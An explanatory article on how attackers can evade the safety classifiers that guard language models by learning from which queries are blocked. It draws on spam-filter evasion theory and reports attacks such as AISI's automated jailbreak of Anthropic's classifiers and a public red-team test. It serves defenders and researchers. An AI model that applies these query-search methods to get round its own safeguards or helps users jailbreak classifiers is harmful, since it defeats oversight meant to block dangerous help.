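# How safety classifiers hold up against attackers who learn from every blocked query

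## What a safety classifier does and what a blocked query reveals

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as allowed or blocked. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use classifiers to keep people from getting help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. Spam filters and virus scanners do a similar job for email and software, and people have been trying to get past them for decades.

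Evasion means getting a harmful input past a classifier with its harmful use intact. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developer meant to withhold. Someone looking for a jailbreak usually gets more than one try. Each input they send is a query, which the guarded system either answers or blocks, and both outcomes reveal something about which inputs the classifier blocks. The open question is how fast a patient attacker can use these outcomes to find a working jailbreak, and what slows that down.

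### From text to score to block

Most classifiers first give the text a score, usually from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning the text looks more harmful. The operator sets a threshold. If a query's score reaches it, the classifier flags the query and the system blocks it. The decision boundary separates inputs that reach the threshold from inputs that don't.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a very simple classifier that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built to guard its models. It is a linear probe, which takes the numbers a language model computes internally as it works, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

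$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

The internal numbers are $\psi$, the weights are $W$, and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any sum to a score between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 4 gives about 0.98. The probe produces a new score with every word fragment, and the researchers smooth the scores over neighbouring fragments so that one odd word doesn't block a whole answer. Bigger classifiers are often language models themselves, but they also produce a score and compare it with a threshold.

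Harmful and harmless requests can look alike. A toxicology student and a poisoner, for example, may type nearly the same sentence. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, some harmful requests will score below it and some harmless ones above it. The harmless requests that the classifier blocks are false positives. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

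In the experiments in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a model guarded by an input filter with a threshold of 0.50 answered 2 of 520 prompts from one standard collection of harmful requests and 15 of 200 from a harder collection. It also refused 27 of 250 legitimate requests. Raising the threshold hardly changed the result on the first collection but let through many more prompts from the second, because the blatant requests in the first scored far above any plausible threshold and the subtler ones in the second did not. Testing a classifier only on blatant requests can therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

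The threshold need not be 0.5. In the tests of *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), two widely used guard models best balanced catches and false alarms at a threshold of around 0.1. An operator can also decide how many false positives are acceptable and set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Their final system flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic to one Claude model. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) let their classifiers refuse 15% of harmless test queries, which they acknowledge is far too many for most real products. An attacker's success rate against one of these settings is a poor guide to the success rate against the other.

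### Where the classifiers sit

An input classifier scores the request before the model answers it. An output classifier scores the answer. McKenzie and colleagues write the combined rule as a pair of conditions: for a request $q$ and a model $m$, the user receives the answer $m(q)$ only if

$$f_q(q) < t_q \quad\text{and}\quad f_r(m(q)) < t_r$$

where $f_q$ and $f_r$ are the two classifiers' scores and $t_q$ and $t_r$ are their thresholds. A jailbreak has to satisfy both conditions, and it also has to get a useful answer out of the model in between.

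Scoring the request and the answer separately can miss harm that shows only when the two are read together. In a summary of its newer system, Anthropic gives the example of an answer about "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the request that set up the phrase as code for chemical reagents. Anthropic therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. It scores the request first and then keeps scoring while the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. To save money, Anthropic runs the cheap probe first. The probe doesn't block anything by itself. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and their combined score determines whether the exchange is blocked.

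A safety classifier may inspect more than the conversation. For the Claude Fable models, the most capable that Anthropic sells to the public, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* calls the blocking rules "intentionally broad" and acknowledges that they produce false positives.

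Safety classifiers are separate from the model's own refusals. Developers also train language models to decline dangerous requests, but a model declines by writing a refusal instead of an answer, so the operator has no separate score to adjust. Refusals are also slower to fix. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is expensive, whereas a developer can update a separate classifier much more often. Refusals are weaker too, and stopped only 14% of a set of advanced jailbreak attempts in a test for Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

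### What the sender can learn

Feedback is whatever the sender can find out about the classifier's decision. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sorted attacks on machine-learning models by how much feedback they need. The same ordering can be extended to chatbots guarded by classifiers, running roughly from most feedback to least.

1. Internal gradients. An attacker who holds a copy of the classifier can calculate how the score would respond to a small change in any part of the input. This amounts to a map with every downhill direction marked.
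2. A score. The sender sees 0.97 for one attempt and 0.95 for the next, and knows that the second was better. With enough scores an attacker can estimate the gradients or train an imitation of the classifier, as *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) notes. Commercial services rarely show scores.
3. A yes or no. The sender learns only whether the query passed.
4. Which layer blocked. This is a yes or no with an address on it, so it is actually worth more than the bare answer. An attacker who knows that the input classifier has stopped objecting can leave that part alone and work on the next one.
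5. A delayed consequence. A warning or a ban arrives after many queries, and the sender has to guess which of them caused it.
6. Nothing. The sender cannot tell a flagged query from any other. An attacker can still build a jailbreak against a similar system and hope that it carries over, which McKenzie and colleagues tried with some success.

Real services mix these grades, and some disclose more than a yes or no. When a classifier stops a request to Claude, the sender receives a status of "refusal", usually with a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a sentence of explanation, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*. If the block comes partway through an answer, the sender can also see how far the answer got. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a different format for refusals that the model writes itself, so the sender can tell whether the classifier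 or the model refused. McKenzie and colleagues had already noticed this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and found that an attacker could work out the same thing indirectly for OpenAI's GPT-5. Services disclose this information because a developer whose harmless request is blocked needs to know why. *Refusals and fallback* also explains how to send the request to another Claude model.

OpenAI relies heavily on delayed consequences. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a customer organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar system for hacking-related activity, in which thresholds apply to a customer's traffic and some customers also get errors on single requests. Sometimes the only sign is a slow response while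 an extra check runs. This is a poor clue for an attacker, because OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

An attacker who gets past the classifier still needs to know whether the answer is correct and detailed enough to use. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers in February 2025, it gave participants an automatic grader that judged each answer. The company pointed out that a real criminal would have no such grader and would have to test the instructions by following them.

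### Why twenty answers can be enough, and why they usually aren't

Suppose a filter gives every message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any message that scores above a secret threshold, say 0.7. The sender can choose the score freely but sees only whether the message passed.

The sender tries 0.5, which passes, so the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 1. The next try is the midpoint, 0.75. The filter blocks it, which leaves the range from 0.5 to 0.75. Then 0.625 passes, 0.6875 passes, and the filter blocks 0.71875. After five answers the sender knows that the threshold lies between 0.6875 and 0.71875, a range one thirty-second as wide as the one at the start. Each answer halves what is left, so after $n$ answers the range has a width of $2^{-n}$. Twenty answers give

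$$2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one part in a million. A sender who tried evenly spaced values without looking at the answers would need about a million queries for the same precision. Hiding the score hardly helps this filter at all.

The twenty-query result does not carry over to a chatbot's classifier. The example works because the sender can set a single dial anywhere, and everything above the threshold fails while everything below it passes. Text has no such dial. A request can change in a vast number of ways, and most changes that make it look harmless also make it useless to the attacker. It is easy to find a request that passes, such as one for a pancake recipe, but the attacker needs one that also does harm.

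The bigger difficulty is that the halving trick needs both passes and blocks. Against a strong classifier, an attacker who starts from a plainly harmful request may get only blocks. If the threshold is 0.9, one version might score 0.999 and another 0.91, but the attacker sees only that both were blocked. The attacker can't tell that the second came closer to passing, so has no reason to build on it.

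Information theory gives a feel for the size of this effect. A yes-or-no answer that comes out "yes" with probability $p$ carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. In the one-number example each midpoint is as likely to pass as to fail, so $p = 1/2$ and every answer carries one full bit. If only one attempt in 100,000 passes, an answer carries about 0.00018 bits. It would take roughly 5,500 of those answers to equal a single answer from the toy filter.

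This is a serious obstacle, but it can be overcome. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies it as the core difficulty of attacking a classifier that reveals only whether it blocked a query. The paper then reports an automated attack that overcame this difficulty against Anthropic's classifiers, using about 660,000 queries. That is far more than twenty, though the queries cost only about $330. The attack ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans.

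### Three things that "degradation" can mean

When people say a classifier degrades, they may be referring to an attacker's search, a change in traffic or a leak. Any of these can increase the number of missed attacks, but each requires different evidence.

In a search, the classifier stays fixed while an attacker keeps trying until something passes. In the February 2025 public test, for example, Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged for the week while 339 people attacked them. Nobody got through all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. By then the participants had learned more, and they had been competing for cash prizes since the third day. The right measure of a search is the number of queries, flags or hours before the first success. To show that feedback rather than persistence made the difference, a tester also needs a comparison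 with attackers who make as many attempts but ignore the answers. UK AISI reports something close to that comparison, in which random search failed completely even against basic classifiers, while the institute's own method succeeded against them.

Drift can happen without a determined attacker, because traffic changes until it no longer resembles the examples the classifier learned from. Researchers can show this by freezing a classifier and running it on dated traffic from people who were not adapting to it. Piet and colleagues did so with jailbreaks and harmless queries from February to December 2023, assuming that attackers either didn't know about their detector or didn't adjust to it. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining largely fixed the problem, which is another sign of drift.

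The same mismatch can exist on the first day. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one guard model correctly classified 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of new prompts that did not come from public collections. The defender can also cause the mismatch. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that a small update to a language model can silently break a classifier that relies on that model's internal numbers.

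In a leak, one person finds a bypass and others copy it. The main sign is identical or nearly identical text arriving from unconnected accounts that had no run of blocks themselves. Copying can be quick. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attack each other's AI systems and can reuse the attacks they receive. Of all the reuse of successful attacks within two weeks, 81% happened on the first day. Players in a game are more eager to retaliate than most people, so copying may not be as fast with chatbots. But jailbreaks do circulate in public, and *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the ones it collected first appeared on the chat platform Discord.

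Leaks and drift are hard to separate in practice. Piet and colleagues drew many of their jailbreaks from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and sampled the popular ones more often, so part of the drift they measured is the spread of shared jailbreaks. The histories of the accounts that got past the classifier are more useful for identifying the cause than the overall miss rate. A long run of flags before an account's first success suggests a search. If the account had no earlier flags, a familiar text suggests a leak, and a text unlike anything in the training data suggests drift.

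## The theory of evading a classifier by asking it questions

Most of the mathematics of searching for a way past a classifier comes from research on spam filters, which in the early 2000s were simple enough to analyse exactly. Spammers were already adapting to them by padding messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with gains and losses. It pointed out that methods for coping with drift don't solve the problem, because they allow for traffic that changes over time but not in response to the filter.

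Their filter was naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. It uses labelled mail to give each word a number based on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate messages. Roughly speaking, it then adds up the numbers for the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. A word like "free" raises the total, and a word like "syntax" lowers it.

In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words and knows every number in the filter. The spammer loses one point for each added word and gains 20 for each spam message that gets through, so they will add up to 20 words. The best plan is to add the most innocent-looking words first and stop as soon as the message's total score falls below the threshold.

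The defender can work out this plan too, and can change the filter to allow for it. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer sends in place of an original spam message $x$. The chance that a piece of spam arrives as the message $x'$ is the combined chance of all the originals that the spammer would turn into $x'$:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

A message with exactly the padding that a calculating spammer would add now looks suspicious for that very reason.

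Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer changed anything and all 481 afterwards. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adjusted one missed 164.

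The recovery is impressive, but the game's assumptions favor the defender. The spammer plans against the ordinary filter and doesn't suspect that the defender has replaced it. Both sides also know each other's costs. A real spammer would know less about the filter at the start but could learn more by testing it.

### Counting the questions

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption of full knowledge, which they called unrealistic. Their attacker can submit any input and see whether the classifier blocks it. Computer scientists call this a membership query, and many guarded chatbots give the same yes-or-no feedback. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one allowed input, and wants to find an allowed input nearly as good as the one the attacker wanted to send.

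"Nearly as good" needs a definition. Suppose an input has $n$ features, such as the number of times each word appears, and write $x^a$ for the attacker's ideal input. Lowd and Meek measure how much worse some other input $x$ is by adding up the changes:

$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

The number $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. For a spammer, removing the product's name would have a high cost and removing an exclamation mark a low one. If every $a_i$ is 1, the cost function is uniform, and the total cost is the number of changes.

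The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier $c$ is the price of the cheapest input that it allows:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x\,:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

Here $c(x)=0$ means that $x$ passes. The minimal cost measures how much the classifier would hamper an attacker who knew everything about it, so it doesn't depend on the number of queries. A classifier with a low minimal cost can still be safe for a while if the low-cost inputs that pass are hard to find.

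Lowd and Meek therefore ask how quickly the number of queries grows with the number of features, $n$. They call a class of classifiers learnable within a factor $k$ if a single method works against every member of the class, always finds an allowed input whose cost is at most $k$ times the minimum, and needs only polynomially many queries. Polynomial growth means growth like $n$, $n^2$ or some other fixed power of $n$. The number of queries may also depend on the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. A defender would prefer exponential growth, such as $2^n$. With 100 features, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

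Their strongest result concerns linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If the features are continuous (can take any value), these classifiers are learnable within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The attacker can therefore get as close as desired to the cheapest possible evasion, though getting closer takes somewhat more queries.

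### Three features in numbers

A small example shows why. Suppose a spam filter computes

$$s = 4x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$$

and blocks a message if $s$ is above 14. The features are the number of mentions of the product ($x_1$), exclamation marks ($x_2$) and words typical of office mail ($x_3$). The spammer knows what the features are but not the weights or the threshold. To keep the features continuous, imagine that half a word is possible.

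The spammer's ideal message mentions the product three times, with five exclamation marks and no office words. It scores 22, so the filter blocks it. The spammer also knows that a blank message passes.

The spammer starts by making the ideal message more like the blank one, one feature at a time. Taking out all three product mentions brings the score down to 10, and the message passes. So product mentions count against a message. The spammer then repeatedly halves the range between zero and three mentions, and finds that a message with five exclamation marks passes with one mention and fails with two or more.

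Next the spammer adds a second product mention to that borderline message, and the filter blocks it again. The message passes if the spammer then removes two exclamation marks or, instead, adds four office words. One product mention must therefore weigh as much as two exclamation marks, and four office words must cancel it out. The spammer still doesn't know that the weights are 4, 2 and −1, but only needs their ratios.

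Now the spammer's own costs come in. Say that losing a product mention costs 10, losing an exclamation mark costs 3 and adding an office word costs 1. The ideal message is 8 points over the threshold, and there are three ways to remove them by changing a single feature:

| Change to the ideal message | Points removed per unit | Units needed | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewer product mentions | 4 | 2 | 20 |
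| Fewer exclamation marks | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| More office words | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The attacker does best by changing only the feature with the smallest weight, because removing a point any other way costs more. For linear classifiers in general, with this kind of cost function, the attacker only has to find the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost and change that one.

Finding each switching point to within about one part in a thousand takes ten yes-or-no answers. The spammer needs four such searches, so about 40 queries are enough. With 1,000 features, it would take about 10,000 queries. In the linear case, every search runs between a message that fails and one that passes, so the spammer avoids the main obstacle for an attacker who faces a strong chatbot classifier, which is having every query blocked.

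### Features that are only on or off

Many spam filters only register whether a word is present, so a spammer can't gradually increase a feature until the classification changes. Lowd and Meek proved that this makes the filter's weights much harder to learn. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the outcome is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

An attacker can evade a classifier without knowing its weights. For linear classifiers with binary features, where every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek found a method that never makes more than twice the minimum number of changes to the message the attacker ideally wants to send. The attacker starts with a message the classifier allows and lists every feature that differs from the ideal message. The attacker then undoes any change the message can pass without, and replaces two changes with a single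 new one whenever the message still passes. The attacker stops when neither step works any more.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the attacker's message has 30 changes when 12 would have been enough. The 12 together have at least as much effect on the classifier as the 30, so the strongest of the 12 must have more effect than the two weakest of the 30 combined. Replacing those two with that one would have worked, so the attacker would not have stopped at 30. The same reasoning applies to any number above 24, twice the 12 needed, so the method can stop only at 24 changes or fewer.

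Some classifiers defeat every efficient search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a short rule that blocks every input except two. The attacker already has one of the two, which is useless, and wants the other. Each query that misses it rules out only one possibility, so the attacker has to make a lucky guess or try an exponential number of inputs.

This isn't much comfort to a defender, because a filter that blocks all mail except two messages is useless. Useful filters learn from examples, which may itself be a weakness. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Bo Li showed that an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer any classifier that can be learned efficiently, although with randomised classifiers the result depends on how the defender randomises.

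### A test on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek then tried their on-or-off method on realistic spam filters. They trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, with almost 290,000 features. They set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which is very strict, although they thought inconsistent labelling exaggerated this figure.

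The simulated attacker didn't know all the features and worked from one of three lists of ordinary English words: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, or 1,000 words picked at random from those the filter used. The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
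|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

Over half of the disguised messages needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more, while the guarantee allowed up to 100% more. An attacker who tried 1,000 random words instead of a whole dictionary needed less than a tenth of the queries and had to change only a few more words. Keeping the features secret would not have protected these filters much, because an attacker needed only a small, easily guessed part of them.

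The figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because the attacker never found a single word that changed the filter's answer. Lowd and Meek expected a real attacker to get around this by starting from another pair of messages or by also changing the subject line, but they didn't test that. They had designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, and they expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could manage with far fewer. The table is best read as a measure of what a simple, general method can do against these two filters.

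### Finding a gap without mapping the boundary

In the three-feature example, the attacker learned the weights before using them, but an attacker doesn't always have to map the decision boundary first. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that making the boundary too complicated to map can fail as a defence.

They studied classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the allowed inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not a banana. These classifiers include linear ones and detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag whatever falls outside. Mapping the boundary of a convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but finding a small change that gets a blocked input across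 the boundary can take far fewer.

Suppose that the blocked inputs form the convex set and that the attacker measures distance from the ideal input as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, as in Lowd and Meek's formula. The inputs within distance $C$ then form a diamond around the ideal input. With $D$ features, the diamond has $2D$ corners, each of which changes a single feature as far as $C$ allows. The attacker tests the corners. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity means that it also blocks everything in between, so no input within distance $C$ evades it. If one corner passes, the attacker has an evasion at distance $C$. Either way, the attacker can adjust $C$ and test again, halving the remaining uncertainty each time.

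With 1,000 features and ten rounds of halving, this takes at most 20,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also found a version that needs fewer queries, and proved that no method can always succeed with fewer queries than there are features. Extra features slow the attacker down only in proportion to their number. The attacker can leave most of the boundary unexplored because they need only one way past it.

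If the allowed inputs form the convex set, the attacker's best evasion may lie between the corners, and the attacker has to find it by a kind of random walk. The number of queries is still polynomial, but it grows roughly like $D^5$. With 1,000 features that is $10^{15}$ before any constant factors, so an attack that needs only polynomially many queries may still be impractical.

The other result concerns the attacker's costs. Suppose the blocked set is convex again, but the attacker measures cost as ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is now cheap to spread many small changes over many features. The best evasion could be almost any combination of them, and testing one feature at a time no longer rules the others out. In the worst case, an attacker who wants to come within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum needs at least

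$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. For a factor of 2, the fraction in the brackets is 4/3. That gives about 1.3 million queries with 100 features and about $10^{62}$ with 1,000. The classifiers are the same as before, and only the attacker's idea of a good result has changed. So there is no single number of queries that a classifier can withstand, even in theory. The number depends on what the attacker is willing to give up.

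### When the filter changes too

All of these search methods work against a classifier that doesn't change. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would still be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues left open what happens if the classifier adapts while the attacker queries it. Other researchers have studied this as a game in which both sides keep adapting.

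Dalvi and colleagues ran a small version of it. In each round, their spammer learned an approximate copy of the current filter from its decisions and adapted to it, and then the defender adapted to the spammer. The filter's performance never settled, but alternated between a better and a worse value, because the same words kept going in and out of use. Once spammers padded their messages with a word, the next filter treated it as a sign of spam, so the spammers dropped it. The filter after that learned to treat the word as innocent, and the spammers picked it up again. Each new filter learned only from the latest round of mail, so a defender who kept older examples might avoid this cycle.

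The outcome of such a game can also depend on who commits first. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) compares two ways of planning a filter. In one, the defender assumes that both sides choose simultaneously and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. This plan is good only if the spammer also plays the equilibrium, there is only one equilibrium, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter when writing the messages. A spammer who can probe the filter violates the last condition, so the defender can no longer rely on the plan.

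The other way is to treat the defender as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which the leader moves first and the follower sees the move before responding. The defender looks for the filter that will do best after the spammer has seen it and reacted. In one version of their model, this amounts to training the filter with uneven margins, so that it has to score known spam further beyond the threshold than otherwise necessary. The extra margin allows for the spammer's later attempts to disguise the spam.

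Brückner and Scheffer trained several kinds of filter on the oldest messages in four email collections and tested them on later mail. In 80 comparisons with a standard linear filter (a support vector machine), their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better in 69 and significantly worse in 6. In 80 comparisons with a filter based on the Nash equilibrium, it did better in 16 and worse in 14, so planning for any kind of reaction seems to have mattered much more than getting the order of moves right. The advantage shrank as the training set grew. It was also small on a collection that covered only a few months, in which spam had little time to change. None of the senders in these collections had seen the filters in the study, so the test shows how well the filters coped with general changes in spam, not how they would do against someone probing them.

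Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of moves depends on which side updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find whatever works best against it, so they are the followers. If the defender retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead. A spammer who picks a trick on Monday will spend most of the week facing a filter already trained to catch it. The spammer should therefore choose a trick that will still work after the filter is retrained, which may be quite different from the one that works best today.

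One might expect the side that reacts faster to gain at the other's expense. In some of the cases that Zrnic and colleagues analysed, both sides gain. One is a formula that predicts an outcome from people's features, while the people, who might be loan applicants, shift their features to get a better prediction. If the formula adjusts after everyone has shifted by an amount $m$, then in suitable units each person gains

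$$\frac{m}{1+m^2}$$

This is largest at $m=1$, where it equals 0.5. Someone who shifts by 2 gains only 0.4, because the formula gives the features less weight when manipulation is heavy. Applicants who have to move first therefore hold back, and the formula stays more accurate. If the formula comes first and applicants can shift by 2, they all do. In the simplest case, without random noise, the formula's error is then 0.40 instead of 0.25, and the applicants are also worse off.

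An attacker who wants help with a weapon and a company that wants to prevent it have little to gain together. Their contest is close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and for those games there is a more general result. If $L$ is the defender's loss, $\theta$ the choice of classifier and $\mu$ the choice of attack, then

$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\theta} L(\mu,\theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\max_{\mu} L(\mu,\theta)$$

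On the left, the defender chooses after seeing the attack, and on the right, before seeing it. Choosing after seeing the attack is never worse for the defender, and it is often better.

This supports frequent retraining only if the defender is the faster side. Zrnic and colleagues assume that one side adapts much faster than the other. Weekly retraining is fast compared with the gradual drift that Piet and colleagues measured, but slow compared with an automated search that can send thousands of queries between updates. The same classifier can therefore be the follower against ordinary users who share jailbreaks and the leader against a determined attacker.

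The theory also averages losses over a whole population and many rounds. That makes sense for spam, because a filter that misses a new trick for two hours and then catches it has done well. A company that guards against biological weapons may care more about whether even one attacker gets through, since updating the classifier two hours after a successful jailbreak can't take back the answer.

Reacting quickly can also let the other side steer the defender's responses. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on. A classifier that retrains automatically on recent traffic might be vulnerable to similar manipulation if attackers can supply enough of that traffic.

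### How well the assumptions fit language

The theorems about queries rest on assumptions that hold fairly well for word-counting spam filters but much less consistently for classifiers that guard language models.

The theory assumes that the classifier is fixed and deterministic, which is often close to the truth. Anthropic's classifiers stayed the same throughout the week of the public test, long enough for a program running around the clock to send many queries. A classifier that scores only the request will normally give the same text the same score each time. One that scores the answer is less predictable, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce an answer that passes and later one that doesn't. A single misleading result can send a halving search into the wrong half. The attacker can repeat a query to check, so this kind of noise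 makes the search longer but not impossible. Nelson and colleagues listed noisy results among the obstacles their theory doesn't cover.

The assumption that queries are free is reasonable as far as money goes. At the price per query that the UK's AI Security Institute paid for its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, the 261,000 queries of the longest median run in the Hotmail experiment would cost about $130. But the theorems count every query equally, whether it passes or not, and real services may penalise the ones they flag. This matters for the methods above, which get many queries blocked. With 1,000 features, an attacker using Nelson and colleagues' method must have 2,000 queries blocked to rule out a single budget. The researchers acknowledged that a search centred on the attacker's real goal would make that goal easy to guess, but set the issue aside because they wanted to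 analyse the best possible attack.

The theory assumes that the attacker knows the classifier's features and can change them one at a time, which is a poor fit for the probe that Anthropic uses to screen traffic. The probe is a linear classifier with continuous features, the kind that Lowd and Meek's strongest theorem covers, but its features are the language model's internal activations, which the attacker can't see or adjust individually. The attacker can only send text, and changing one word may change many activations at once. Nelson and colleagues had seen this problem in spam filtering, where a spammer has to send a real email and it is generally difficult to work back from a desired set of features to a message that has them. The problem is at least manageable when the features are word counts.

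The attacker could treat words as the features, since they are easy to control, but a good language classifier isn't linear in words. "Kill" means different things in a question about a neighbour and a question about a frozen computer program, so the word has no fixed weight. Assuming convexity doesn't help either, because there is no natural midpoint between two sentences, and dangerous requests about viruses, explosives and hacking probably form separate clusters with many harmless questions in between.

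Without linearity or convexity, none of the fast methods is guaranteed to work. Some classifiers that lack both properties are exponentially hard to search, as the rule with two allowed inputs shows, but the theory gives no reason to think that companies use such classifiers. The institute's attack succeeded even though it had no such guarantee.

**A cost function that captures lost usefulness** is the assumption that fits worst. Lowd and Meek's function adds up a separate value for each change, but in language, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can leave it intact. The synonym version of Dalvi and colleagues' game came closest to dealing with this by allowing only replacements with a similar meaning, but it still counted each replaced word as one point, however well the synonym fitted.

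The mismatch can help either side. If there are many ways to say the same thing, an attacker may have a huge supply of equally useful rewordings, and the classifier has to catch all of them. But a small change can also make a text useless. A spam message with twice as much padding as necessary still advertises the product, whereas technical instructions with one wrong step may be worthless. For such instructions, a method that is guaranteed to come within a factor of 2 of the best disguise may still produce something useless.

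The spammer in these models can also work out the cost of any message by looking at it, but someone attacking a chatbot has to check the answer that comes back. A count of queries doesn't include that work.

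## The record of spam filters

The first spam filters used hand-written rules, each aimed at a specific feature of spam, such as a subject line in capitals. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues instead trained a program on examples to tell spam from legitimate mail. They also weighted the two kinds of error differently, since losing a real message is usually worse than seeing an advertisement.

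*A Plan for Spam* (2002), an essay by the programmer Paul Graham, made statistical filters popular. Willison (2002) reported that in Graham's tests, a simple filter missed 5 of every 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. Graham later told an interviewer, Haskins, that earlier filters of this kind had worked so poorly that people took them as evidence against filtering. In the essay, Graham argues that spammers can get around any other barrier but still have to deliver their message, so they can't get around a program that recognises it.

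By August 2003 spammers were writing messages specifically to beat such filters, but Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that he was still catching over 99.7% of spam. Zdziarski, who also wrote filters, complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008) that the field had slid back into the cat-and-mouse game that statistical methods were supposed to end.

Spammers have to deliver a message but can reword it each time, which weakens Graham's argument. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster point out that spammers can easily change their wording, while the people who maintain filters have to keep updating the filters.

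### What it is worth to know which messages arrived

In 2004 John Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile, a free spam filter he worked on, with and without feedback. He describes the results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). Without feedback, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of these messages got through.

In the other attack, each message contained a web bug, a remote image that loads when the recipient opens the message, revealing that it arrived. Graham-Cumming used these signals to train a second filter to identify which added words helped messages get through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the filter.

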